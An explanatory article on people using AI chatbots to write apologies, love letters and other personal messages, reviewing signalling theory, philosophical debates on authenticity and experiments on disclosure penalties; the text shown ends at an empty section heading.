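# AI-Written Personal Messages: Perceived Sincerity, Disclosure and the Effect on Relationships

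## What it means to have an AI write a personal message

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT to write apologies, thank-you notes, condolences, love letters and breakup texts, which they send under their own names. A fifth of the US adults polled for YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) had used AI to write an email to someone, though the question did not separate personal from work email. Psychologists and communication researchers study how recipients judge these messages and their senders, and how having AI do the writing affects the sender.

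For an experiment in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write an apology from a fictional man named John. In the scenario, John helps a friend plan a neighbourhood fair and suggests some large changes, which the friend accepts. At the next community meeting, most people harshly criticise those parts of the plan, and John asks ChatGPT for a short text message to say sorry. The message ChatGPT wrote admits that many of the unpopular parts were his idea and adds, "I honestly thought they'd help, but I guess I messed up."

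If the friend learns that an AI wrote the apology, they might find it less sincere, meaning less likely to express what John really feels. They might also decide that John put little time or thought into it, or that he is a colder person than he seemed. The relationship might change too, and, for example, the friend might not answer or might not ask John to help next year.

People can judge a message, its sender and their relationship with the sender differently. Khadpe and colleagues give the example of a hasty text full of typos, which can annoy its reader without making them doubt that the friend who sent it is caring. They also cite research on persuasion in which people found arguments just as convincing when they believed an AI had written them, but trusted the AI less as a source. A study that measures only one of these three judgments therefore provides little evidence about the other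 two, and some of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from comparing results about messages with results about senders.

Researchers call this AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines it as communication between people in which a computational agent works on a communicator's behalf by modifying, augmenting or generating messages. (The paper credits the phrase to a colleague, Xiao Ma.) The definition covers a text that AI writes for John to send to his friend. If John complains to a chatbot about a meeting, the definition does not apply, because he is not communicating with a person. It also excludes the algorithm that decides which of his posts his friends see, because the algorithm does not write on his behalf. Advice is harder to classify. If John asks a chatbot whether he owes an apology and then writes one himself, the AI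 has influenced the message without writing or editing it.

### Degrees of help

Hancock and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT existed, and their examples draw heavily on spelling correction and Gmail's suggested replies. Their definition now covers anything from correcting a typo to writing a love letter that the sender barely reads, so it helps to separate these uses.

| Degree of help | What the AI does | What John does |
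|---|---|---|
| Correction or translation | Fixes spelling and grammar, or puts the text into another language | Writes the whole apology |
| Suggested replies | Offers a few short, ready-made answers | Taps "So sorry!" |
| Rewriting a draft | Changes the wording, tone or order of an existing text | Pastes in his draft and asks for something less defensive |
| Drafting from notes | Turns a few points into a message | Types "fair, my changes, feel bad, still friends?" |
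| Full generation | Supplies the content as well as the wording | Types "apologise to my friend about the meeting" |

AI ghostwriting is the far end of this range, where the AI writes most or all of a message sent under the sender's name. The last two rows clearly count as ghostwriting, and a heavy rewrite may too.

The order of the rows is a slight simplification. Hancock and colleagues distinguish the magnitude of the AI's changes from its autonomy, which is how far it operates without the sender's supervision. The two usually rise together, but with a suggested reply the software writes every word while the sender still looks at the options and picks one.

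Most people accept the lightest help without a thought. Hancock and colleagues find it absurd to demand that people disclose autocorrected spelling, and they describe machine translation as widely accepted too. Translated text often carries a notice, but its purpose is to keep readers from blaming the sender for odd phrasing. Even people who dislike AI in private correspondence tend to make exceptions for help with language. In ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), Scott Claessens, who researches how people judge AI users, and Olivia Tai, an artist who collects anonymous confessions about AI use, accepted that it could be justified for couples without a shared native language and for people with dyslexia.

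In *Delegating Before Learning*, Ren and Cho (2026) interviewed twelve students about their academic messages. The students described AI in five roles: corrector, polisher, composer, advisor and deliberator (which works out the message and writes it). Ren and Cho argue that at some point along this range, the student stops being an author whose text the AI reviews and starts reviewing text the AI wrote. Students past that point checked whether the message looked like AI and whether it sounded like them. Some sent the text unchanged and others cut sentences that didn't sound like them or filled in real names, but nobody reworked a whole message. The evidence is thin because it comes from a preliminary analysis of six of the interviews, and these students used AI far more for messages to instructors than to friends. Still, the shift from writing to approving is probably much the same when the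 message is an apology.

Even the uses of AI in the upper rows may alter the sender's voice. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people wrote paragraphs giving their views, with and without AI, and some 10,000 readers judged the writers. The AI-assisted paragraphs changed readers' impressions on all 29 attributes that the researchers measured, both when the AI worked from bullet points and when it had the writer's full paragraph. The writers routinely accepted the AI version as a fair statement of their views and preferred it to their own. Paragraphs of opinion are not apologies, and a changed impression need not be a worse one. But a sender who asks only for a polish may come across as a somewhat different person and not notice.

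The table leaves out one kind of help because it adds no words to the message. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a paper on AI support for gratitude writing, contrasts direct co-writing, where the person and the AI alternate or combine their contributions, with scaffolding, where the AI helps people find and develop an experience worth writing about and leaves them to express it. An AI scaffolding John's message might ask him which of his suggestions he regrets and why he pressed for it.

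### Older helpers

People had help with intimate messages long before software existed. Scribes wrote letters for people who could not write, and friends have long read over each other's difficult letters. Claessens pointed out to ABC News that people already rely on pre-written birthday cards and put other people's poems in love notes. The best-known romantic ghostwriter is Cyrano de Bergerac, the hero of Edmond Rostand's 1897 play, who writes the letters with which a handsomer but less eloquent man courts Roxane. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) refers to him in its headline.

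Each of these helpers had a limit. A greeting card takes almost no effort, but it reads the same for every buyer, and the recipient can see that a card company wrote the verse. Cyrano wrote for one reader, who did not find him out for years, but his help depended on a gifted man's time and discretion. A chatbot removes most of these limits. It can write for one particular reader, in seconds, for next to nothing, and the text need not show where it came from. Hancock and colleagues observed that senders commonly do not disclose the AI's part, so the recipient presumably takes the words for the sender's own. Some Britons even have AI write their Christmas cards, as TechRadar's *AI is even writing our Christmas cards now* reported.

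Two of these advantages, tailoring and saved effort, are weaker in practice than they sound. An AI can tailor a message only to what it knows about the recipient. Ren and Cho describe prompts as short as a request to ask a professor for an extension. The result is a competent email that could go to any professor and includes none of the history between the student and this one. John's one-line prompt would likewise produce an apology that could go to any friend. He can supply the details himself, but then he does some of the work he wanted to avoid. Checking also takes work, and Ren and Cho leave open whether delegation saves any effort once the sender has made sure that the message sounds right and does not read as machine-written.

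### How to read the experiments

Many experiments on AI-written messages are vignette experiments, in which participants imagine a situation and rate the people in it. The larger of the two that Khadpe and colleagues ran had 280 participants in the United States, who each filled in a ten-minute online survey. Those in the apology groups read that they had grown close to John, a fellow member of a community organisation. They then read about a fair and a bad meeting before seeing his text message.

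Some participants also saw an AI label, a line that read "parts of this message were written with the help of AI." Chance alone decided who saw it. This random assignment spreads people who distrust AI, or who forgive easily, about evenly between the groups, so if the groups rate John differently by more than luck would explain, the label must be the cause. Both groups read the same message, written by ChatGPT, but the people who saw no label had no particular reason to suspect AI had written it.

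Participants then rated John on eight traits from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Some traits were favourable, such as kind and trustworthy, and others, such as cold and unfriendly, were scored in reverse. The average of the eight is his warmth, meaning how kind, trustworthy and well-meaning he seemed. John scored 5.83 without the label and 4.75 with it. A disclosure penalty is a drop like this in a recipient's opinion of the sender when the recipient learns that AI was involved and the text stays the same.

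Whether a drop of 1.08 points is large depends on the length of the scale and on how much people's answers vary. Researchers therefore divide the difference between the two averages by the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation) and call the result d. The standard deviation was 0.60 in the group without the label and 0.99 in the group with it, or about 0.82 when combined, so d is 1.08 divided by 0.82, or roughly 1.3. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so this drop counts as large.

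The effect size, d, can also be read as the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw no label rated John higher than a randomly chosen person who saw one. If the label made no difference, that chance would be 50%. If the ratings follow a bell curve, it is about 56% for a d of 0.2, 71% for a d of 0.8, and 82% for the d of 1.3 found for John. Even with an effect this big, the person who saw the label would rate John higher in about 18 of every 100 such pairs.

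A d also has a margin of error, which is wide when groups are small. Each group in this experiment had 33 to 36 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.8. Papers usually also report whether a result is statistically significant, which means that chance alone would seldom produce a gap so large. Significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the gap, so a trivial difference can be significant in a study of thousands, while a substantial one may not be in a study of thirty.

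A harder problem is that the participants had known John for only a few minutes. The survey told them that the friendship was strong, but they had no memories of him to weigh against one text message, and their answers had no consequences. A real friend might shrug off the label, knowing that John is hopeless with words and means well, or might take it much harder because the hurt is real. The ratings don't show which reaction is more common, so we can't treat d = 1.3 as an upper or lower limit on the damage to an actual friendship. Khadpe and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios gave them precise control over the message and the label but could not show whether recipients would behave any differently, and they call for studies of live interaction.

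The label is also artificial, since few real messages tell the recipient for certain that AI played a part. Label experiments therefore measure what happens when recipients know AI was involved, not when they only suspect it or never consider it.

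## Why it matters who wrote the words: effort, signals and sincerity

People who saw a line mentioning AI beneath John's apology rated him about a point less warm than people who saw the same apology without it. In explaining this drop, researchers mostly agree that a reader loses something when AI does the writing, but they disagree about what is lost, and therefore about when the loss should be large and how a sender could make up for it.

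### The cost of writing

Someone who has wronged a friend has a reason to apologise whether or not he is sorry, so the words alone prove little. Costly signalling theory explains how an apology can be believable anyway. The economist Michael Spence introduced it in 1973 to explain why students pursue degrees in fields they may never work in: a degree shows employers that its holder was able to earn it. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) explains that people act when they expect to gain more than they give up, so an observer who sees someone give something up learns that the act was worth it to that person. The signal works only if a faker would lose more than he gained by sending it.

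Suppose, using invented numbers, that being forgiven is worth 4 units of effort to John. If he is sorry, he has probably gone over the meeting in his head already, and writing the apology takes 2 units. If he is indifferent, he first has to work out why his friend is upset and then fake some concern, which takes 6. He therefore writes the apology only if he is sorry, so a friend who receives one can conclude that he is. Once ChatGPT reduces the effort to almost nothing in both cases, John sends the apology either way, and his friend can't tell from it whether he is sorry.

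Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that if AI does only part of the work, halving the effort for both sincere and indifferent writers, some difference in effort remains. A message can then still signal sincerity, but only when the benefit to the writer is smaller. In the example, the effort falls to 1 for a sincere John and 3 for an indifferent one. An indifferent John will now write to gain something worth 4, so the apology no longer works for a serious offence. It still works for a small one, where forgiveness is worth only 2, less than the effort he would need to make.

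Zhu and Molnar's *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies the theory to personal writing. It draws on earlier work by Chaudhry and Wald, in which a signal seems costly when it is hard to fake, verifiable and self-sacrificing. A handwritten apology is harder to fake, easier to verify and slower to produce than a text message. Generative AI may weaken all three qualities. Anyone can now get a fluent apology tailored to its reader, the reader has no way to check who composed it, and the sender gives up only a few seconds. Even handwriting now shows only that the sender copied the words out. The signal loses its value only if readers take this into account, though, and *Blissful (A)Ignorance* found that they still form overly positive impressions of senders despite the wide use of AI.

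*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) compared real job applications on an online labour platform before and after large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, became available. Before, workers who put more effort into an application sent stronger signals. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, more effort went with weaker signals, although signals were stronger on average than before at every level of effort. The link between effort and signal strength also weakened for applications written without the tool, perhaps because some of those workers were using a chatbot elsewhere.

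AI replaced very little effort here. Before the change, more than three quarters of the applications whose effort the platform could measure took under two minutes. An apology as short as John's takes about as long to type, so a message may work as a signal even when it takes little effort. But employers choosing between strangers are in a very different situation from friends making up after a quarrel, and the result shows only that the mechanism operates in one setting.

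Losing a costly signal is not always bad. Spence noted that signalling can waste resources and put some people at a disadvantage, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that people may sometimes be better off without it. In the economic model of *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), AI assistance improves on unaided signalling when it saves more resources than are lost to development costs and less accurate assessment. Senders in the model can also produce hard evidence, and once that evidence alone deters imitators, nobody needs costly extra production to stand out. Between friends, the closest equivalent is probably later behaviour, such as John taking his share of the criticism at the next meeting. People who write badly but behave well might benefit if less depended on the message.

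### Proof of understanding

Wojtowicz and DeDeo use their own term, mental proof, for an observable action that certifies an unobservable fact about someone's mind, such as an intention or a value. Costly signalling is one way to supply such proof. They borrow another from computer science, where a proof of knowledge lets one party convince another that it knows something without revealing it. In a sound procedure, an honest party always succeeds and a bluffer almost never does. Exams work in roughly this way, since a few well-chosen questions show whether a student understands far more than the questions cover.

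An apology also has to show the recipient both understanding and effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite four requirements from Aaron Lazare, who wrote a book on the subject: an apology should identify the people involved, acknowledge the incident in detail, recognise the harm, and affirm that the behaviour broke a norm. The writer can't do this well without understanding what happened and how it felt to the other person. An apology fails if it addresses the wrong thing or looks dashed off.

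By Lazare's standard, the message in John's name was thin, because it contains nothing about what it was like for his friend to sit through the criticism. Readers who saw no label still rated him as very warm, so they can't have needed much proof that he understood. Much of the label's effect probably came from removing the impression that he had made the effort himself.

The distinction matters because AI can help to different degrees. If John types in details that only he knows and has the AI arrange them, the message still contains his knowledge, though little of his effort. If he types a one-line prompt, it contains neither his knowledge nor much of his effort. His friend sees only the finished text and may be unable to tell which he did, but can find out by asking. The computer scientists who devised these procedures observed that a written proof has to cover every possible question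 in advance, while in an exchange the doubter chooses the questions. A phone call should therefore restore some of what is lost when AI writes the text.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect mental proof to matter most where people could gain by deceiving others and have no other way to establish their credibility, as in new relationships, anonymous exchanges and claims that are hard to check, such as a claim to care. Old friends have years of evidence about each other, but an apology comes just after the sender has given the recipient a reason to doubt that evidence. The theory also implies that light AI help should do little harm. In an experiment they cite, by Glikson and Asscher, correcting spelling and grammar did not make an apology seem less authentic, but heavy AI use did.

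### Effort as a contribution

Two older theories of close relationships treat effort as part of what partners give each other, rather than as evidence of something else. In the investment model, people stay committed partly because of what they have already put into a relationship and would lose by leaving. In equity theory, people are most content when what each partner contributes is in fair proportion to what each gets back. Liu, Kang and Wei's *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023) uses both theories to argue that people who see their partner making less effort may be less satisfied and more uncertain.

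The equity and signalling accounts can differ when the recipient already believes the sender is sincere. Suppose a woman married for thirty years has no doubt that her husband is sorry. On the signalling account, she has little reason to mind that ChatGPT wrote his apology, because she doesn't need a signal. On the equity account, she may still mind because he skipped his share of the work. He could make up for it with other work, such as cooking dinner, even though that wouldn't prove he understood what he had done wrong.

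If effort is what matters, it shouldn't matter whether a person or an AI helped the sender. *What if I Use Help for This?*, by Wei, Kang and Liu, treats help from other people online and help from AI as the same kind of threat to the effort that a close relationship needs. The Liu, Kang and Wei experiment fits this. Help from another person did not differ significantly from AI help in perceived effort or relationship satisfaction, according to Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023).

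### Apologising in borrowed words

Philosophers ask whether a ghostwritten apology is an apology at all. J.L. Austin used the term "performative" for utterances that do something, as when an umpire puts a player out by calling the player out. A promise binds the person who makes it, and an apology repairs something between two people. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, argues that "emotional outsourcing" leaves out some of the action that gives such words their meaning.

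Such acts have sincerity conditions, which are states of mind the speaker must have for the act to be sincere. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz discuss the philosopher Nick Smith's twelve features of a full apology, which include accepting responsibility, committing to reform, having the right intentions and feeling something appropriate, such as guilt or sympathy. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology for its own mistake is no better than a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold, but that the same sentences could be a sincere apology if a human said them in an appropriate context.

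This suggests that borrowed words can be sincere. Unlike ChatGPT, John was responsible for the changes, may well feel bad about them and can act differently next year. Couples also marry using vows that someone else wrote, and nobody thinks the vows bind them any less. The Prindle Institute essay likewise finds nothing wrong with relying on a script in itself, and calls the taboo on drawing attention to scripts unfair to neurodivergent people, who may find explicit scripts easier.

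The sender still has to mean the particular words, however. In the experiment's message, John claims he "honestly thought" his changes would help. ChatGPT made that up, since the scenario contained nothing about what he thought. If he sends the message without noticing, he may have told his friend something false about his own thinking. This risk grows as the AI supplies more of the content.

The debate about outsourcing intimate messages began well before ChatGPT. In *Today's Apps Are Turning Us Into Sociopaths*, the philosopher Selinger (2014) wrote about BroApp, which sent automated daily texts to the user's partner. It came with twelve ready-made messages and switched itself off in "no bro zones", such as the partner's home, where an automatic text would expose the app. Selinger thought it might be a parody but took its makers' reasoning seriously. According to the philosopher John Danaher's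 blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), Selinger's wider worry is that relying too much on some outsourcing technologies may corrode people's virtue.

Danaher's 2018 paper *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* separates two objections in Selinger's work. One is that automated messages deceive. Danaher finds this weak, because someone could ask an assistant on Monday to text their partner three affectionate messages during the week and mean every one of them. BroApp probably was deceptive, but Danaher regards it as an exception.

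Danaher takes the other objection more seriously. Some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking of the recipient at that moment, and automation removes that. He calls this as close to an in-principle objection as anyone is likely to find, though it covers only some messages. A text to say that you have arrived safely is useful whoever or whatever sends it. He also raises the puzzle that people often answer "I love you" with "I love you too" without thinking, and few object. Critics of automated messages could accept that both are bad, or argue that habits are more under a person's control than an app is, or that habits have deeper roots. Danaher doesn't think the puzzle defeats the objection, though it does weaken it. He advises against AI help when it replaces the immediate, conscious engagement that gives an act its value. That counts more heavily against BroApp than against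 John, who at least had his friend in mind when he asked for the message.

In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, Battisti (2025) gives the example of Jamie, who pastes an argument with a partner, Kia, into ChatGPT, reviews its replies and sends them. The replies match Jamie's intentions and the couple make up, but Battisti thinks Jamie has still done wrong. He argues that secrecy can't fully explain why, because Kia might be just as unhappy if Jamie were open about using ChatGPT. Lack of effort can't explain it either, because some people apologise well with little effort and nobody blames them. Nor does using ChatGPT have to show a lack of commitment, since an insecure person might use it precisely because the relationship matters so much.

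Battisti argues that partners owe each other some things in person. He can pay a gardener to mow the lawn he promised to mow, but he can't pay a psychologist to console his partner after her sister's death, even if the psychologist would do it better. He puts apologies in the same category as consolation. To meet this kind of obligation, Jamie has to go through the thinking and feeling that produce the apology, and the result has to fit the person Kia knows. A chatbot trained on all of the couple's old messages might write one that fits, but Jamie would still have skipped the thinking. Battisti allows translation, grammar checks and a chatbot that asks questions to help Jamie understand the quarrel. He accepts that a friend who dictates the reply raises the same problem as ChatGPT, but he expects chatbots to cause it more often because they are always available and rarely refuse.

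Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, replies that people can use AI reflectively, as co-authors. In his version, Jamie refines the prompt, changes the output and stops only when the message seems right. On this view, choosing and endorsing words is a way of writing them. Jamie might also find words that would not have come otherwise, and using the tool out of a sense of duty to make amends has moral worth.

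In *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, Battisti (2025) discusses an apology that Jamie writes to Kia with ChatGPT's help. Battisti argues that Kia can't tell which parts are Jamie's. At best, Kia can put off judging the apology and see whether Jamie learns to apologise better. Battisti adds that Jamie can't have a duty to apologise better than Jamie currently can.

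Lavazza seems to have the stronger argument about authorship, at least for careful users. Kia's difficulty is about what Kia can know, so Jamie could reduce it by showing Kia the drafts, and a letter edited by a friend would pose the same difficulty. Battisti's requirement that Jamie do the thinking is more persuasive, but someone who spends an evening rejecting drafts because they aren't quite true has done a good deal of thinking, unlike someone who sends the first draft. If recipients share Battisti's view, they should object to AI in apologies and condolences, even when the sender is open about it and the text is good, but not in household schedules.

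### A weaker clue to character

Khadpe and colleagues designed their experiments to separate two readings of the drop in warmth. AI use might count against the sender, as a sign that he is cold and calculating. Or it might only make the message a weaker clue to what he is like. They call the second reading the signal diagnosticity explanation. A message is diagnostic if warm people and cold people differ a lot in how likely they are to send it. They measure this with a score that they took from earlier work on social judgment:

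validity = P(warm person would write this) / [P(warm person would write this) + P(cold person would write this)]

Participants rate both likelihoods from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely). The score is the warm person's rating divided by the sum of the two ratings, so 0.5 means that the message does not help to tell the two kinds of person apart. Suppose a reader rates a warm person's likelihood of sending the apology at 8 and a cold person's at 2. The score is 8 / (8 + 2), or 0.8, which points towards warmth. If the AI label moves the ratings to 6 and 5, the score falls to 6 / 11, or about 0.55, and the apology becomes very weak evidence of warmth. A blaming message rated 3 and 6 scores 0.33, which points towards coldness.

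The first study had 119 participants in four groups. Some read John's apology. Others read a version in which John had organised the fair and the participant had suggested the changes. In that version, John wrote to say he was upset and had trusted those suggestions. Without a label, the apology scored 0.75 on average and the blaming message 0.39. With the label, both scored 0.50.

If we treat the ratings as probabilities, a reader who thinks John equally likely to be warm or cold would be 75% sure that he is warm after the unlabelled apology, but still only 50% sure after the labelled one. A friend who was already 95% sure would rise to about 98% after the unlabelled apology and stay at 95% after the labelled one. The label should therefore make much less difference to someone who knows John well, provided the offence hasn't shaken that person's opinion of him.

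The apology result fits both readings, since the label may have cancelled what the apology showed or counted against John by about the same amount. The blaming message is a better test, because a mark against John should make him look even colder, while a weaker clue should make him look less cold. His score rose from 0.39 to 0.50, which fits a weaker clue, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.21, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five). Khadpe and colleagues used a strict test that adjusts for several comparisons. Calculated from the published averages, the p-value for this comparison alone would be near the usual threshold of 0.05. With about 30 people in each group, the evidence is suggestive at most.

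The second, larger study had eight groups and added messages in which John thanked the participant or bragged about his own contribution. Khadpe and colleagues registered their predictions in advance. John's average warmth ratings in this study were as follows.

| Message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

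The drops for thanks and apologies were significant, but the small rises for brags and blame were not. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI labels weaken both good and bad impressions.

The results support only part of that conclusion. With about 35 people per group, the plausible range for the label's effect on bragging runs from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 0.75, and for blaming from a loss of nearly 0.4 to a gain of about 0.65. This rules out a uniform penalty of about a point for every message. A small penalty is still possible, and the results don't establish the gain that dampening implies. The registered prediction was only that warmth would not fall for brags and blame, which is easy to meet with small groups.

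The unfriendly messages were also not very unfriendly. John scored 4.08 for both, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so there was little coldness for the label to reduce. A harsher message would test this better. Other theories also fit the pattern. Few people have a reason to fake coldness, so on the signalling account a blaming message that took little effort should be about as believable as one that took a lot. And people don't feel cheated when a friend puts less effort into blaming them.

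Khadpe and colleagues asked the 139 participants who saw a label why they thought John had used AI, and sorted the answers into 145 reasons. The most common, with 73, was that John needed help finding the right words. The others were the sensitive topic (30), saving time (22), laziness (11) and disregard for the recipient (9). Saving time and laziness together made up less than a quarter of the reasons, fewer than the effort theories would suggest. Participants who saw a label also rated John as less competent, at 4.09 against 4.70. The reasons and the ratings both suggest that readers doubted his skill with words more than his feelings, although people's explanations of their own judgments are not always a reliable guide to what caused them.

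## Experiments that tell recipients an AI wrote the message

One line about AI lowered John's warmth rating by about a point on a seven-point scale, but that experiment tested only one apology from one imagined acquaintance. Other researchers have told people about AI's part in writing love letters, hospital cards, work emails and social media posts, and most also found a disclosure penalty. Its size depended mainly on the message's purpose and how much of it the AI wrote.

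### Help from a machine, help from a person

Liu, Kang and Wei published one of the first of these experiments in 2023. In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*, 208 adults each imagined that a close friend, Taylor, had offered them emotional support, given them advice or celebrated their birthday. Taylor did this alone, with help from an AI system or with help from another person, and each participant read one of the nine resulting versions. Participants who read that Taylor had used AI thought Taylor had made less effort, were less satisfied with the friendship and were less certain how much it mattered to Taylor. Help from another person had about the same effects, as the effort theories predict, and participants did not find it significantly more appropriate than help from AI.

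Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) made a similar comparison with a hospital card in *The illusion of empathy*. Their 120 participants read about Anna, who had either just had her first child or was terminally ill, and saw the printed card that came with flowers from her friend Roberta. The message was a warm thought and a hope that Anna would find strength and love. Participants rated its authenticity from 1 to 5, learned how Roberta had produced it, and rated it again. The average fell from 3.78 to 2.08 among those who learned that she had used ChatGPT, and from 3.80 to 2.15 among those who learned that she had asked the florist, a stranger, to write it.

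Dorigoni and Giardino emphasise that ChatGPT caused the steepest declines. Ratings of how respectful the card was fell by 1.02 points for ChatGPT and 0.75 for the florist, but the size of the change did not differ significantly between the two on either measure. Their data therefore fit Liu, Kang and Wei's result better than their summary implies.

A modest extra penalty for AI help is still possible. Liu, Kang and Wei had about 70 people for each kind of help and Dorigoni and Giardino had 40, so both studies could easily have missed a gap of less than half a standard deviation. The drop in ratings for Anna's card is probably also inflated. Participants rated the card, learned a surprising fact about it and immediately rated it again, so they could guess that the researchers expected a change.

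### The tasks that people judge most harshly

Taylor's three tasks were all personal, so they can't show whether people mind AI help in general or only for certain tasks. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) compared a much wider range in six preregistered experiments with 3,935 British participants in total. Participants judged people who had used AI for tasks ranging from computer code, daily schedules and dinner recipes to apology notes, love letters and wedding vows.

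Participants rated people who used AI lower across many tasks, and ratings fell by far the most for vows, love letters and apologies. People who used AI for these seemed less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. Using AI for code, recipes and schedules drew much less criticism. Participants also thought less of the work itself when AI had helped.

These results complicate the idea that people penalise a lack of effort. Participants thought that someone who used AI for a recipe had also made less effort, but hardly held it against them. Unlike a recipe, a love letter is partly meant to show that the writer cares. Claessens and colleagues conclude that saving effort on a personal task does harm because people infer that the words are less the sender's own and that the sender cares less. This is close to the signalling theories, and it explains why a husband can use ChatGPT to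 plan the wedding seating without trouble, but not to write his vows.

In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, the University of Kent's account of the research, Collins reports that people who used AI for personal messages were still judged more negatively when the text was of high quality and they were honest about using AI. Gonzales, in *Using AI for apologies could cause 'Canadian Sorry' to lose its soul*, describes a best case that Claessens and colleagues also tested, in which the sender used AI only for ideas and feedback, copied nothing word for word and was completely open about it. For code and recipes, this removed the damage to the person's perceived warmth and morality. For love letters, vows and apologies, participants still rated the sender as less warm, less moral and less authentic than someone who had used no AI. However, participants were judging strangers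 and had not received the messages themselves.

The same pattern appeared in Japan. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people there to rate the writers of six kinds of text. These included personal correspondence (an email to a friend after a long silence, a thank-you letter and a letter to a friend in hospital) and factual writing, such as an encyclopaedia entry about an animal. After the first rating, the researchers told participants that a certain percentage of the text came from AI, highlighted those sentences and asked for a second rating. In fact, GPT-4o had written every text and the researchers chose the highlighted sentences at random, so any effect of the percentage came from what readers believed.

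Ratings fell for all kinds of writing. On the statements about how caring the author was, letter writers lost about half a point more per statement than writers of factual texts, on a scale from −3 to +3. They lost about a third of a point more on trustworthiness. Nakano and colleagues write that AI use boosted the letter writers' perceived competence, but in their model competence ratings fell on average for letters too, though by less than for factual texts.

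Those averages leave out the most relevant text, an apology letter, which Nakano and colleagues classed as persuasive writing along with a campaign speech and a comment on a news article. In a written comment, one participant who believed that AI had done a tenth of the work on the apology said that even a little AI made them question whether it was sincere.

In Nakano and colleagues' data, readers who considered themselves skilled at using or recognising AI penalised authors less for a high AI share on several measures, though which skill mattered varied by measure. The penalty may therefore depend a good deal on the recipient, and a sender who knows the recipient is better placed to predict it than someone relying on the average.

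### How much the AI wrote

Nakano and colleagues varied the AI's supposed share of the text from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. As the share rose, ratings fell on all five measures, including whether the reader wanted further contact with the author. The reasons readers gave also changed. Of the 103 comments about laziness or missing effort, 77 were about texts in which AI had supposedly written at least half. Of the 183 comments that treated AI as an acceptable helper, 125 were about texts in which its supposed share was below half.

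The amount of AI help also affects how people judge apologies. *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) reports three scenario studies about a conflict between colleagues. Participants found an apology less genuine, and were less willing to forgive, when the person apologising had chosen to use AI tools. Admitting the AI use did not help. But when the sender picked only one of three available tools, the apology seemed as genuine as an unaided one. Glikson and Asscher suggest that people take this restraint as a sign that the final wording is closer to what the sender first meant to say.

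Their paper came out in March 2023 and covers machine translation, among other subjects, so the tools were probably more modest than a current chatbot. For AI that can write the whole apology, *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) is a better guide to how the degree of AI involvement changes the effect, although the text it tested was not a personal message. Its 547 participants read a short piece in favour of remote work by a man called JT, as either a work email or a social media post. They then learned that JT had written it himself, that he had used an AI tool to refine and present his thoughts, or that an AI tool had written it without his help or oversight. Their average ratings of JT's trustworthiness, from 1 to 7, were as follows.

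| Who wrote it | Social media post | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT with AI | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| AI alone | 4.15 | 4.11 |

When AI wrote the whole message, JT lost about 1.4 points in both settings (d of about 1.1), which is close to the effect on John. When AI only assisted, he lost 0.79 points for the social media post (d = 0.7) and a statistically insignificant 0.15 for the email. Work messages didn't earn more trust overall, contrary to what Sahebi and colleagues had expected, but the setting did change how readers judged partial help. Perhaps people now expect office emails to have passed through some software but still expect a personal post to be in the poster's own voice. A text to a friend is surely closer to the post than to the email.

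In the bottom row, JT sent an opinion he had neither drafted nor checked, which few senders do. Even someone who types "apologise to my friend about the meeting" has chosen the subject, and most people read a message before they send it. Ghostwriting in practice probably falls between the last two rows.

Professors Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman studied a message that is half professional and half personal, an email in which a manager congratulates a team on reaching its goals. In their experiment, 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States each read one of eight scenarios (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*). The email came from either the participant or the participant's supervisor, and AI's part ranged from light edits to writing most of the text from a short prompt.

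When AI gave light help, 93% of readers agreed that the supervisor was the email's author, compared with 25% when the help was heavy and they couldn't see the prompt. Over 80% thought the supervisor sincere in the light version, but only about 40% did in the heavy one. Yet readers found the heavily assisted emails no less effective, and most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI this way. An employee can therefore find an email effective and accept the boss's use of AI, but still conclude that the boss was insincere. The main purpose of an apology between friends is to show sincerity, so one that seemed insincere would achieve little.

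In these experiments, heavy help did far more harm than light help, but the results differ on whether light help does any harm. Glikson and Asscher found no harm from one tool, while the best-case apology in the experiments by Claessens and colleagues still lost warmth. The kind of help may explain the difference. A grammar checker changes how John says sorry, while a chatbot that supplies ideas may also change what he is sorry for, which is the part his friend most needs to come from him. This is only a guess, since nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of help in one experiment, and the distinction wouldn't have reassured the Japanese reader who objected to 10%.

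### Telling, hiding and being found out

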